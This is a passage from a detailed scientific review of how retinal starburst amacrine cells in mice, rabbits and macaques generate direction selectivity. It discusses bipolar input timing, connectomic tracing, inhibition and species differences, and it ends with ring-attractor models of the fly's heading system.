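Calcium imaging suggested that the outer dendrite is more depolarised at rest than the cell body, partly because bipolar cells constantly release some glutamate, so some calcium channels are already active. This voltage gradient makes the two ends of the branch different, and a computer model with such a gradient and active channels preferred outward motion. *Tetrodotoxin-Resistant Sodium Channels Contribute to Directional Responses in Starburst Amacrine Cells* (2010), also based on recordings in rabbits, adds sodium channels as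 a possible contributor. The explanation may not fully apply to mice, because it requires steady glutamate release, and Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023) note in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* that it is unclear whether mouse bipolar cells provide this.

Inhibition between starburst cells is another possible explanation. Where an east-pointing branch of one cell meets a west-pointing branch of its neighbour, westward motion is inward for the first branch and outward for the second, so the neighbour releases more GABA and suppresses the first branch's response. Eastward motion activates the neighbour's branch only weakly, so the first branch can respond. This mutual inhibition can enlarge a small initial preference.

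Hausselt and colleagues blocked the receptors for GABA and glycine, the retina's two main inhibitory transmitters, and most signs of the direction preference remained. Their rings stayed within the area of the cell's own dendrites, so the experiment did little to test inhibition triggered from further away. In *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016) removed either GABA release or GABA receptors from mouse starburst cells. The On pathway needed inhibition of its starburst cells when an object moved across a noisy background, but not when the background was plain. The Off pathway needed inhibition from other types of amacrine cell to perform at its best.

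### Tracing bipolar inputs with different timing

Some types of bipolar cell respond later than others. In *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) proposed that slower types contact a starburst branch near the cell body and faster types contact it further out. The delay would then occur before the signals enter the starburst cell. Tracing could have refuted this idea by showing an even mixture of types along the branch, or the reverse order.

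They used Briggman and colleagues' images of a block of mouse retina large enough to contain whole starburst dendrites. A neural network had divided the images into small fragments of neurons. Paid laboratory workers, along with volunteers who played an online game called EyeWire, joined the fragments that belonged together.

An EyeWire player received a small cube of images in which part of one neuron was already coloured, and coloured the rest. Since new cubes had no answer key, the game gave each one to several players, typically five to ten, and awarded points for agreement. The players' combined vote was much more accurate than any single player. More than 100,000 people registered, but the 100 most active completed about half of all the cubes.

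Starburst dendrites are so thin that they can seem to end where they continue, and only volunteers who passed a special series of training cubes could work on them. Volunteers eventually did most of this tracing, and laboratory staff corrected 8% of their starburst cubes. Neither volunteers nor experts could trace the bipolar axons accurately within such small cubes, so laboratory staff traced those axons in blocks about 100 times larger.

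The finished set contained 195 axons of Off bipolar cells and 79 Off starburst cells, more than half of the Off starburst cells in the block. Kim and colleagues sorted the axons into five types by their shape, size and depth in the retina. They had to estimate which axons made synapses with which starburst cells, because the stain hid the inside of the synapses and nobody knew a reliable outward sign of bipolar synapses comparable to the wrap-around swellings at starburst synapses.

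Kim and colleagues therefore used the area of contact between two cells as a proxy for synapses. The proxy is imperfect because neurites often touch without forming a synapse. Contact area can show where synapses are possible, and probably where they are common, but not how many there are.

Types 2 and 3a touched the starburst cells more than the other types did. Type 2 covered more of the starburst surface near the cell body, and type 3a covered more of it further out. Contact with all types was sparse near the tips. Two other groups had already measured the timing of these types by imaging calcium or glutamate, and found that type 2 lagged type 3a by 50 to 100 milliseconds. The slower type therefore had more contact near the cell body, as the hypothesis required.

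The shape of the starburst cell could explain part of this order. Its dendrites lie slightly deeper in the retina at 80 micrometres from the cell body than at 20, and type 3a axons lie deeper than type 2 axons. Kim and colleagues calculated how much contact each type would make if contact depended only on overlap in depth. The actual contact with type 2 fell much more steeply with distance from the cell body than they calculated. Types 3b and 4 reach the same depth as type 3a but touched the starburst cells far less. Some starburst dendrites also passed through a bipolar axon's branches without touching them.

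These exceptions affect which direction the cell prefers. An estimate based on depth alone would give the outer branch strong input from type 4, which responds later than type 2, and that order would favour inward motion. The tracing was therefore necessary even though anatomists already knew the depth of each cell type.

### How a lag favours outward motion

Two inputs might sit 50 micrometres apart on a branch, with the one nearer the cell body taking 100 milliseconds longer to respond. For simplicity, the far input's delay can be set to zero. A bar moving outward at 0.5 millimetres per second reaches the near input at time zero and the far input at 100 milliseconds. Both signals therefore enter the branch at 100 milliseconds and add up to a high peak.

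When the bar moves inward, it reaches the far input at time zero, and that input responds at once. The bar reaches the near input at 100 milliseconds, and that input's signal arrives at 200. The two signals are 200 milliseconds apart and produce two smaller peaks. The total input is the same for both directions, but voltage-sensitive calcium channels can turn the higher peak from outward motion into disproportionately more calcium and transmitter release.

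For inputs a distance *d* apart, a lag τ and a speed *v*, the time between the two signals is |*d*/*v* − τ| for outward motion and *d*/*v* + τ for inward motion. With the same distance and lag as before, this gives:

| Speed (mm/s) | Time between signals, outward (ms) | Time between signals, inward (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 75 | 125 |

At high speeds both intervals approach the 100-millisecond lag, so the advantage of outward motion shrinks. At low speeds both intervals become long, and two brief signals would hardly overlap for either direction. Outward motion can still have an advantage at low speeds if the near input keeps responding while the bar remains over it and the far input responds only briefly. The bar then reaches the far input while the near one is still active. During inward motion, the far input's burst has mostly passed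 before the near input starts.

Type 2 cells do respond in a more sustained way than type 3a cells. Kim and colleagues included both differences in a mathematical model of the branch's output *O* at time *t*:

*O*(*t*) = [∫ *W*(*x*, *t* − *t*′) *I*(*x*, *t*′) d*x* d*t*′]⁺

*W*(*x*, *t*) = *U*s(*x*)*v*s(*t*) + *U*t(*x*)*v*t(*t*)

*I*(*x*, *t*′) is the brightness at position *x* along the branch at an earlier time *t*′, and *W* is the weight given to light at that position after a delay of *t* − *t*′. The integral adds the weighted brightness over all positions and earlier times, and the superscript plus sets negative results to zero. *U*s and *U*t describe where the sustained type 2 and transient type 3a inputs lie, and Kim and colleagues estimated them from the contact areas. The functions *v*s and *v*t give the time course of each response.

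Each of the two terms in *W* would, on its own, respond equally strongly to stripes drifting in either direction. Their sum responds more strongly to one direction because the two sets of inputs differ in both position and timing. The branch is therefore a form of correlation detector, which compares signals from neighbouring points after delaying one of them. Werner Reichardt developed the best-known version in work on insects.

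The transient response has a positive phase followed by a negative one. In the model, the positive phase coincides with the sustained response during outward motion and strengthens it. During inward motion, the sustained response coincides with the negative phase instead and is partly cancelled, much like the veto Barlow and Levick had proposed. Since bipolar cells excite starburst cells, the negative phase can only mean that the bipolar cells release less glutamate than at rest, so this part of the mechanism requires a fairly high resting rate.

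A lag before the synapse also solves the problem at the cell body, because the inputs would coincide for outward motion wherever an electrode measured them, even if voltage spread instantly through the branch. Kim and colleagues calculated that the delay within a passive dendrite is much shorter than the lag between types 2 and 3a. Both delays favour outward motion at the tips, so both explanations can be true.

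### The same order in the On pathway

Kim and colleagues had traced only Off cells. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, traced 77 On starburst cells and 271 On bipolar axons in the same block. Type 7 axons touched the starburst dendrites mainly near the cell body, and two subtypes of type 5, 5t and 5i, mainly at intermediate distances. Contact was again sparse towards the tips.

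Greene and colleagues first had to identify the subtypes of type 5 bipolar cells. Axons of a single bipolar type normally tile the retina with little overlap. When the team divided the type 5 cells into two groups, many axons in one group overlapped heavily, but dividing the cells into three groups removed most of the overlap. The third subtype, 5o, touched the starburst cells much less than the other two did. Type 6 cells also made little contact with them, although type 6 axons spread through all the depths that On starburst dendrites occupy.

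The On result is weaker evidence for a difference in timing than the Off result. Greene and colleagues had no agreed measurement of the lag between types 7 and 5, so they inferred that type 7 is sustained and type 5 transient from the depth of each type's axons. Most studies had found sustained types near the edges of the inner retina's synaptic layer and transient types near its middle. At least one study contradicted this pattern. Greene and colleagues also relied on contact area, for the same reason as before.

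### Recordings from the cell body disagree

Kim and colleagues had proposed a physiological test. Light falling further out along the dendrite should produce a later response at the cell body if delay within the dendrite dominates, and an earlier one if the bipolar cells' timing dominates, even though the signal has further to travel.

Stincic and colleagues (2016), in *Time course of EPSCs in ON‐type starburst amacrine cells*, measured the excitatory currents in mouse On starburst cells while stimulating the dendrites with light, either near the cell body or far from it. Near and far inputs produced currents with the same time course. Their simulations of reconstructed cells suggested that travel along the dendrite would not have altered the time course of far inputs enough to hide a difference. The team concluded that differences in input timing cannot explain the direction preference of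 On starburst cells.

A year later, Fransen and Borghuis (2017) reported the opposite in *Temporally Diverse Excitation Generates Direction-Selective Responses*. In both On and Off cells, stimulating the far dendrites produced faster and more transient excitation than stimulating near the cell body. Passive travel along a dendrite slows and spreads a signal, so it could not have created this difference. A model given the measured inputs strongly preferred outward motion.

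The conflict is narrower than the two conclusions suggest, because Fransen and Borghuis found the difference mainly in Off cells, which Stincic and colleagues did not test. The results for On cells remain hard to reconcile. Both groups recorded at the cell body, where an electrode controls the voltage in long, thin dendrites poorly. Such recordings also cannot show exactly where each synaptic input lies on the dendrite.

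### Glutamate along a single branch

Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, avoided these problems by measuring glutamate where it arrived. They gave mouse On starburst cells a surface protein that glows more brightly when it binds glutamate. In a few retinas, only scattered cells made the protein, so the team could follow the signals along single branches. They shone a spot of light 200 micrometres wide onto the retina for two seconds and divided the glutamate signal during the last second by its initial peak. This index runs from 0 for a purely transient response to 1 for a completely sustained one.

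Across 20 branches, the average was 0.33 near the cell body and 0.16 further out. A larger sample, with many starburst cells labelled at once, gave 0.34 and 0.21. The team also measured glutamate release from type 7 axon terminals, which was sustained, as Greene and colleagues had assumed. They could not get the sensor into type 5 cells, so the source of the transient signals is still only inferred from the wiring.

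The glutamate signals near the cell body and further out began at about the same time and rose equally fast. The imaging therefore supports a difference in how long the inputs last, at least for On cells, but not a fixed lag between them.

The difference was also clearer with spots larger than 200 micrometres, which may explain why an earlier survey using small spots had found similar timing across bipolar types. When Srivastava and colleagues showed a rapidly changing random pattern, they found no significant difference between near and far inputs. With this stimulus, both had a positive phase followed by a negative one, although the model needs this shape only in the far inputs. Drugs that blocked inhibition reduced the sustained part of the response, but the near inputs remained more sustained than the far ones.

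To estimate the effect on the branch, Srivastava and colleagues converted the glutamate signals into rates of vesicle release. During steady light, near sites released about three vesicles a second and far sites about one. They fed these rates into a simplified model branch with six sustained inputs and twelve transient ones, placed according to anatomical data. The model branch preferred outward motion. Swapping the two kinds of input made it prefer inward motion, and making the inputs all sustained or all transient greatly weakened the preference.

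The reversed preference was weaker than the original, so the properties of the model dendrite must also have favoured outward motion. The arrangement of inputs mattered mainly at speeds below 0.5 millimetres per second. Real starburst cells prefer outward motion at speeds from about 0.1 to 2 millimetres per second, and the timing of these inputs can contribute little at the upper end of this range.

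### Moving bars instead of flashes

Researchers had usually measured the lag of bipolar cells with stationary flashes of light. Gaynes and colleagues tested whether the lag stayed the same when something moved. They imaged glutamate arriving at mouse starburst cells and sorted the recording sites by their responses to moving bars, which gave seven groups for the On pathway and six for the Off pathway. The groups with the longest lags after a flash tended to respond earliest to a moving bar, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two delays.

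The width of a cell's receptive field accounts for the reversal, because a moving bar enters a wide field well before it reaches the centre. If a bar moves at 0.5 millimetres per second, it enters a field extending 100 micrometres from the centre 200 milliseconds before reaching the centre. A cell with this field and a lag of 100 milliseconds therefore starts responding 100 milliseconds before the bar reaches the centre. If another cell's field extends only 25 micrometres, the bar enters it 50 milliseconds before the centre, and with a lag of 50 milliseconds the cell starts responding just as the bar arrives there. The cell with the longer lag thus responds earlier relative to the bar's position.

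Gaynes and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −0.99, between the timing of the motion response and the width of the receptive field. These correlations compare groups of sites, not individual cells. Most groups had narrow fields, so the few with very wide ones probably influenced the result strongly. Even so, a model of motion can't simply use the 50 to 100 milliseconds from flash experiments.

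The team then built a detailed model of a starburst cell with 200 bipolar inputs. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the inputs over 100 generations, keeping and altering the versions that gave the strongest direction preference in the calcium signal at the tips. It tested each version with bars moving at five speeds. The team also ran the model with inputs restricted to the responses they had recorded. The average direction selectivity index (DSI) reached these values, here as percentages:

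| Bipolar inputs in the model | DSI | Approximate ratio of outward to inward response |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal inputs, free to differ in every property | 37% | 2.2 |
| Ideal inputs, differing only in speed of rise and decay | 35% | 2.1 |
| Ideal inputs, differing only in lag | 29% | 1.8 |
| Ideal inputs, differing only in receptive field size | 19% | 1.5 |
| Best combination of recorded Off inputs | 21% | 1.5 |
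| Best combination of recorded On inputs | 17% | 1.4 |
| Identical recorded inputs, Off | 7% | 1.2 |
| Identical recorded inputs, On | 5% | 1.1 |

The algorithm's best combinations of recorded inputs had sustained inputs near the cell body and transient ones further out, the same order that Kim and colleagues had inferred from contact areas. This order roughly tripled the direction preference compared with identical inputs. The recorded responses fell short of the ideal ones largely because they were too slow. The best far input in the On pathway took about 300 milliseconds to rise, while the ideal one took 45.

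Even 17% and 21% are upper limits for this mechanism in the model, because the algorithm could place each kind of input wherever it worked best. In real starburst cells, especially On cells, the zones of near and far inputs overlap. Gaynes and colleagues concluded that the recorded inputs need other mechanisms to produce a preference as strong as that seen in experiments.

The model also raises the possibility that some of the direction preference Hausselt and colleagues had attributed to the starburst dendrite came from its bipolar cell inputs. A bipolar cell can respond differently to an object that appears inside its receptive field than to one that enters from outside. It might therefore also respond differently to rings that expand from a starburst cell than to rings that contract onto it.

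### How much the order of inputs explains

On a favourable reading, the tracing led physiologists to a real property of the circuit. Kim and colleagues proposed an order of inputs that nobody had measured, and Greene and colleagues extended it to the On pathway. Glutamate imaging then found sustained and transient inputs in the proposed order along On starburst branches. In a model branch, this order is enough to produce a preference for outward motion, and swapping it reverses the preference.

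On a sceptical reading, the imaging confirmed a weaker hypothesis than the original. The lag that motivated the proposal did not appear between near and far inputs in On cells, and lags changed when the stimulus moved. The remaining difference in duration can contribute to direction preference mainly for slow motion, and it disappears with rapid random patterns. The recordings by Stincic and colleagues are also still evidence against the proposal for On cells.

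The evidence suggests that the order of inputs contributes to the starburst cell's direction preference, but not that it is the main cause at all speeds. Tracing could not have shown more than this, because all the rival explanations were compatible with the same order. A branch could have sustained inputs near the cell body and still get most of its preference from active channels or inhibition. The synapse counts between starburst and ganglion cells were more decisive because one rival explanation had predicted equal numbers from both sides.

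Experiments that remove one mechanism at a time have not identified a single cause either. Hanson and colleagues found that removing the inhibition between starburst cells barely weakened the preference, but also bypassing the bipolar cells almost abolished it. This fits the idea that bipolar inputs with different timing create the preference. But bypassing the bipolar cells also removes the steady excitation that Hausselt and colleagues think maintains the voltage gradient along the dendrite, so the result fits their explanation too.

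More recent work has added to the list of mechanisms. *Dendritic mGluR2 and perisomatic Kv3 signaling regulate dendritic computation* (2024) reports that a glutamate receptor in the dendrites and potassium channels near the cell body regulate how mouse starburst cells process motion. *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*, a commentary from the same year, attributes the preference in mammals to a "cornucopia of mechanisms" that rely on differences along the dendrite. It adds that the much more compact starburst cells of larval zebrafish seem only weakly direction-selective, though technical limits may explain that result.

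The bipolar cells may also provide some of the direction preference. Gaynes and colleagues cite evidence that a few terminals of types 2 and 7, the types that contact starburst cells near the cell body, release more glutamate for one direction of motion. Nobody yet knows whether those terminals contact starburst branches that point in their preferred direction. To find out, researchers would have to record from individual terminals and then trace those same terminals to the branches they contact. A wiring diagram that lists only cell types would not be enough, because terminals of the same type differ in their preferences.

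## Whether the starburst circuit is the same in mouse, rabbit and monkey

Hausselt and colleagues studied the starburst cell's direction preference in rabbits, while the teams that traced bipolar inputs and imaged glutamate worked with mice. Anyone who combines these results assumes that the two species have the same circuit. Tracing suggests that rabbits and mice share most of the circuit's parts but arrange them differently.

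### Inputs and outputs along the mouse dendrite

Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, traced starburst cells in a 50 by 210 by 260 micrometre block of retina from one adult mouse. The stain showed the inside of each synapse, so the team could identify bipolar synapses directly instead of estimating them from contact area. They began with an On–Off direction-selective ganglion cell and followed its inhibitory inputs back to four starburst cells, two On and two Off. They then marked the input and output synapses on all of these cells' dendrites within the block.

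The output synapses were on the outer third of the dendrites, as expected. Bipolar cells made their synapses mainly on the inner two-thirds. Inputs from other amacrine cells were only on the inner third, and most came from neighbouring starburst cells. The bipolar inputs to the Off cells fitted the proposed order of sustained and transient types less closely than the contact areas had, because synapses from type 2 cells overlapped with those from types 1 and 3a.

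Rabbit starburst cells also have their outputs on the outer third of each dendrite, but Famiglietti reported in 1991 that they receive excitation and inhibition along the whole dendrite. He and others found that rabbit starburst cells contact one another near the tips. Ding and colleagues compared four mouse cells from a single animal with a rabbit map that covers about half the dendrites of one Off cell. The sample is small, but the difference is large, because starburst cells inhibit one another at opposite ends of the dendrite in the two species.

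Starburst cells inhibit each other in both mice and rabbits. *Protocadherin-dependent dendritic self-avoidance regulates neural connectivity and circuit function* (2015) reports recordings from pairs of mouse starburst cells 35 to 175 micrometres apart. The recordings confirmed inhibitory synapses between the cells, like those already known from young rabbits, but did not show where on the dendrites the synapses are.

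Mutual inhibition can sharpen direction preference if it connects branches that point in opposite directions, as most of the connected pairs in the mouse did. Ding and colleagues tested whether synapses form selectively between such branches. They marked every place where the outer third of a neighbour's dendrite passed within a micrometre of the traced cell, and measured the angle between the two branches. These angles did not differ significantly from those at actual synapses. A neighbour's tips can usually reach the inner part of a cell only by growing towards it, so geometry is enough to explain the pattern. In contrast, Briggman and colleagues found that the synapses from starburst cells onto ganglion cells favour branches pointing in the ganglion cell's null direction, a preference that contact alone could not explain.

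### The same movement in a smaller eye

A rabbit's eye is about five times as wide as a mouse's, so an object that moves through one degree of the visual field crosses five times as much retina. Direction-selective ganglion cells in the two species nevertheless respond to similar speeds in degrees per second. Starburst cells are roughly the same physical size in both, and also in the macaque monkey, for which Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst*, give the corresponding conversion:

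| Animal | Retina per degree (µm) | Speed on the retina at 10 degrees per second (µm/s) | Visual angle covered by a starburst cell 250 µm wide (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 30 | 300 | 8.3 |
| Rabbit | 150 | 1,500 | 1.7 |
| Macaque | 200 | 2,000 | 1.3 |

The speed on the retina matters because mutual inhibition depends on timing. During outward motion, excitation reaches the tips of a branch before inhibition from the neighbours arrives, whereas during inward motion the inhibition comes first and must still be present when the excitation arrives. If the image has to travel 100 micrometres between triggering the inhibition and triggering the excitation, the delay is 67 milliseconds at 1,500 micrometres per second. At 300 micrometres per second it is a third of a second, and much of the inhibition may have faded by then. The delay is shorter if the inhibition overlaps more closely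 with the bipolar inputs.

Ding and colleagues simulated a starburst cell surrounded by six others and measured the calcium near one of its tips. They changed the distance between cell bodies to move the inhibitory contacts along the dendrites. When the cell bodies were 145 micrometres apart, the neighbours' tips reached the inner dendrites, as in the mouse. At 200 micrometres, the contacts lay further out, as in the rabbit.

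Both versions preferred outward motion at speeds above 500 micrometres per second. Below that, the preference weakened in the rabbit version, while the mouse version kept it at speeds as low as 100 micrometres per second. Because the eyes differ in size, both limits correspond to about 3.3 degrees of visual angle per second. Different layouts can therefore give two animals a preference for outward motion over a similar range of speeds in the visual field.

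To test the prediction for the mouse, the team filled mouse starburst cells with a calcium dye and moved bars across the retina at 30 to 2,000 micrometres per second. The dendrites remained direction-selective down to at least 100 micrometres per second, which confirms that mouse cells work at low speeds. The experiment does not show that the position of the inhibition is the reason, because it left that position unchanged. The prediction for the rabbit is supported by earlier recordings of ganglion cells, whose selectivity falls at low speeds.

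When Ding and colleagues spread the bipolar inputs evenly along the whole dendrite in the mouse version of the simulation, the cell came to prefer inward motion. Rabbit starburst cells have bipolar inputs along the whole dendrite but still prefer outward motion. *Realistic retinal modeling unravels the differential role of excitation and inhibition* (2021), another simulation study, found that weak mutual inhibition strengthened the outward preference, while strong inhibition could reduce it in cells with dense excitatory input near the tips. The effect of moving one kind of synapse thus depends on the position and strength of the others. Real starburst cells also receive inhibition from dozens of neighbours, not six.

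### Blocking inhibition in rabbits and mice

The difference in layout may explain why two experiments conflict. Hausselt and colleagues showed expanding and contracting rings to rabbit starburst cells, and most of the direction preference survived when they blocked inhibition. When Ding and colleagues showed similar rings to mouse starburst cells and blocked one class of GABA receptor, the preference became significantly weaker. The rings covered only the area of the cell's own dendrites. In the mouse, this area contains the synapses from neighbouring starburst cells, so the rings could trigger inhibition that they would largely fail to trigger in the rabbit.

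Blocking inhibition in the mouse also weakened the direction preference for moving bars, especially at high contrast. The simulation suggests this happens because, without inhibition, strong excitation drives the response close to its maximum for both directions, leaving little difference between them.

The drug could instead have acted on bipolar cells, which also have GABA receptors. Ding and colleagues reply that it should then have weakened the preference in rabbits too. They assume that bipolar cells work alike in the two species, which is hard to take for granted given the difference they found in the starburst cells.

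Not every experiment in mice shows a large role for this inhibition either. Hanson and colleagues had to bypass the bipolar cells as well as remove this inhibition to make starburst dendrites non-directional. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the On pathway needed the inhibition only against a noisy background. Species differences therefore explain some of the disagreement, but differences in the stimulus probably explain more.

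### Direction-selective ganglion cells in the macaque

For decades, physiologists found direction-selective cells in the visual cortex of monkeys but not in their retinas, and many concluded that primates compute the direction of motion only in the brain. In *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022), Kim, Peterson and colleagues suspected that earlier recordings had missed a rare cell type. They injected a dye into the brain areas that receive signals from the retina, and the dye travelled back along the axons to the ganglion cells. Bright light then spread it through each cell and revealed the cell's full shape.

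The team sorted the cells into 19 types, which made up about 97% of the ganglion cells away from the centre of the retina. One type had two layers of dendrites, at the depths of the On and Off starburst cells. It was direction-selective, with an average direction selectivity index of 0.82 in 26 cells, although the stimuli varied between experiments. The type accounts for only about 1.5% of ganglion cells, so a survey could easily miss it. Rabbits and mice have four such types, which make up about 12% of their ganglion cells. Kim, Peterson and colleagues found only one such type in the macaque. Its cells preferred various directions, but neighbours tended to share a preference.

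*Conserved circuits for direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022) reconstructed On starburst cells from the central retina of a macaque and found that they selectively contact a ganglion cell resembling one that helps other mammals keep their gaze steady. This suggested that the ganglion cell was another direction-selective type, though the evidence at that stage was only anatomical.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina*, then recorded from what is probably the same type. They found a candidate type through its gene expression, imaged the responses of whole fields of cells to moving bars, and then used antibodies to identify the cells. The 16 candidate cells were more sharply tuned than the 140 other responsive ganglion cells in the same fields. In six of them, blocking GABA receptors reversibly reduced the DSI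 from 0.49 to −0.10.

The drug blocks inhibition from every source, so its effect does not prove that the inhibition came from starburst cells. Images of starburst dendrites wrapped around the ganglion cell's dendrites make this likely, and the result matches the effect of blocking GABA in mice and rabbits. Wang and colleagues also used gene expression and antibody staining to identify a candidate cell type in the human retina, which makes up just under 1% of ganglion cells there.

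### The macaque starburst cell

Kim, Peterson and colleagues also made the first recordings from macaque starburst cells. The cells preferred outward motion, as in other mammals. At the cell body, the response to contracting rings was about a quarter of the response to expanding ones. Blocking GABA receptors left the preference intact, unlike in the mouse.

Adding a chemical that weakens feedback from horizontal cells to photoreceptors, however, removed the preference by increasing the response to inward motion. This feedback gives each bipolar cell a suppressive surround. Light near the centre of the cell's receptive field excites it, and light further out reduces the response after a short delay. A ring that appears over the centre and moves outward excites the cell before the suppression begins, whereas a ring arriving from outside triggers the suppression first. The bipolar cells themselves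 can therefore respond directionally to rings, as Gaynes and colleagues' work in mice had suggested. This explanation does not extend to ordinary bars, which cross the whole field and so enter and leave the surround symmetrically. Inhibition might still matter for them.

The team then reconstructed the central 150 micrometres of one On starburst cell they had recorded from, where it received 48 bipolar synapses. Midget bipolar cells, which give sustained responses, made 25 of them, at an average of 35 micrometres from the cell body. DB4/5 bipolar cells, which give transient responses, made the other 23, at an average of 54 micrometres. The two groups overlapped widely, but their order matches the one proposed for mice, which involves different bipolar types.

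Wu and colleagues used this reconstruction to compare two sources of direction preference in a simulated macaque starburst cell: the delay as signals travel along the dendrite, and the difference between sustained and transient inputs. They ran each simulation 30 times, varying the positions of the bipolar cells, both with the two kinds of input and with sustained inputs only. The delay mattered most for narrow bars moving fast and worked best near 2,000 micrometres per second. The difference between inputs mattered most for wide bars moving slowly.

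A repeat of the comparison used a mouse cell with about 340 bipolar inputs, all on the inner two-thirds of the dendrites, while the macaque cell had about 88 spread over the whole tree. Each mouse input was weaker to compensate for the larger number. Despite these differences, the two cells had similar direction selectivity indices, and the contribution of each mechanism depended on speed and bar width in much the same way.

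Their index divides the difference between the two responses by the preferred response alone, so it gives higher values than the usual DSI. An index of *I* converts to a DSI of *I*/(2 − *I*). In one macaque example, a narrow bar produced a voltage DSI of 0.16 after conversion. Adding calcium channels raised the voltage DSI to 0.30, and the DSI of the calcium signal itself was 0.64. The average gain over many runs was much smaller because the channels open abruptly above a threshold, and in some runs the responses to both directions crossed it, while in others neither did.

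The agreement between mouse and macaque covers only part of the circuit. Wu and colleagues left out inhibition, where mouse and rabbit differ most. Their result implies that the number and spread of bipolar inputs have little effect on these two mechanisms.

Eye size still affects the speeds at which the mechanisms are useful. A speed of 2,000 micrometres per second on the retina corresponds to 10 degrees per second for a macaque but about 66 degrees per second for a mouse. The delay within the dendrite therefore works best at moderate speeds in the monkey and only at high speeds in the mouse. This fits the suggestion that mice need closely placed inhibition to detect slower motion.

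### A shared computation with different wiring

In all three species, starburst branches respond more strongly to outward motion, and blocking GABA abolishes or greatly reduces direction selectivity in the ganglion cells tested. The species differ in where starburst cells inhibit one another, in the types and density of bipolar inputs, and in the number of ganglion cell types. So although a mouse wiring diagram is a good guide to what a macaque starburst cell does, it is unreliable for identifying which synapses a drug must block to stop the cell from doing it.

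It is harder to show that eye size caused the differences. Baden (2024), in *The vertebrate retina*, points out that the ancestral circuits no longer exist, so biologists must infer them from living species. Mice and rabbits are more closely related to each other than either is to monkeys, yet rabbits and macaques both have bipolar inputs along the whole starburst dendrite. The mouse arrangement may therefore be newer, which would fit the eye-size argument. But the three species differ in many other ways, including how and when they use their eyes.

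The argument also predicts that macaque starburst cells inhibit one another near the tips of their dendrites, as rabbit cells do. The reconstruction by Kim, Peterson and colleagues covers only the centre of the dendritic tree, so it cannot test this. Newer reconstructions, including those in *Connectome of a human foveal retina* (Kim, Packer and colleagues, 2025) and the mouse resource *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026), have widened the choice of tissue. *Synaptic Inputs to OFF Parasol Ganglion Cells in Macaque Retina* (Marshak, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the amacrine cells that supply one of the main ganglion cell types.

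## How the fly's brain holds a sense of heading

A direction-selective cell in the retina signals motion only while something is moving, but a sense of heading has to last longer. A fly that stops in the dark receives no new evidence about which way it faces, yet it still needs its heading when it sets off again. Theorists worked out how a network of neurons could store a direction, and more than twenty years passed before anyone traced such a network.

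### The ring attractor

The theory grew out of work on head-direction cells in rats, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Taube and colleagues reported in 1990 that the cells use landmarks as a reference but keep their tuning in darkness. In the mid-1990s several theorists, including Skaggs and Zhang, proposed that the cells maintain their directional signal by exciting and inhibiting one another, in a network now known as a ring attractor.

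One can picture the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, wherever they lie in the brain. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, and cells with very different preferences inhibit one another. A single patch of neighbouring cells, the activity bump, then keeps itself active and silences the rest. Its position around the circle represents the heading. Since the connections follow the same pattern all the way round, no angle is more stable than any other. The review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous family of equivalent steady states, along which the activity can move without changing its overall shape.

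A simple version of the model has *N* neurons with evenly spaced preferred directions θ:

τ d*r*ᵢ/d*t* = −*r*ᵢ + *f*(Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + *I*)

*W*ᵢⱼ = [*J*₀ + *J*₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)]/*N*

Here *r*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, and *I* is a constant input to every neuron. *W*ᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i*. The function *f* converts a neuron's total input into activity. In the simplest case it sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *J*₀ is negative and adds the same inhibition to every connection, while *J*₁ controls the part that depends on the angle between the two neurons.

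Take eight neurons 45° apart, with *J*₀ = −2, *J*₁ = 4 and *I* = 6.04. Each neuron excites itself with a weight of 0.25 and its immediate neighbours with a weight of 0.10. The weight is −0.25 between neurons 90° apart, −0.60 at 135° and −0.75 at 180°. Suppose the neuron at 0° starts with an activity of 10 and the one at 180° with 8, while the others are silent. The equation then gives:

| Preferred direction | Start | After 2τ | After 5τ | After 10τ | Final state |
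|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 45° and 315° | 0 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 90° and 270° | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 135° and 225° | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both peaks fall at first because they inhibit each other. At the start, the neuron at 0° has a total input of 2.5 and the one at 180° only 0.5. The weaker neuron's input soon drops below zero and its activity dies away, which lets the neurons around 0° recover. They settle into a bump that lasts as long as the constant input does. If the neuron at 180° had started slightly ahead, the bump would have formed there instead.

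Recordings from rodents fit the theory well. According to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), the states of the several thousand neurons in the mammalian head-direction network form only a one-dimensional ring. But the cells are scattered over many brain regions, and nobody had been able to measure the connections among them.

### A bump of activity in the fly

The fly's compass neurons, called EPG neurons, form a visible ring. Their dendrites lie in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the central complex, where each of the roughly 50 cells occupies a wedge about 22.5° wide. Their axons run to the protocerebral bridge, a row of 18 compartments, and to a small structure called the gall. The name EPG combines the initials of the three structures.

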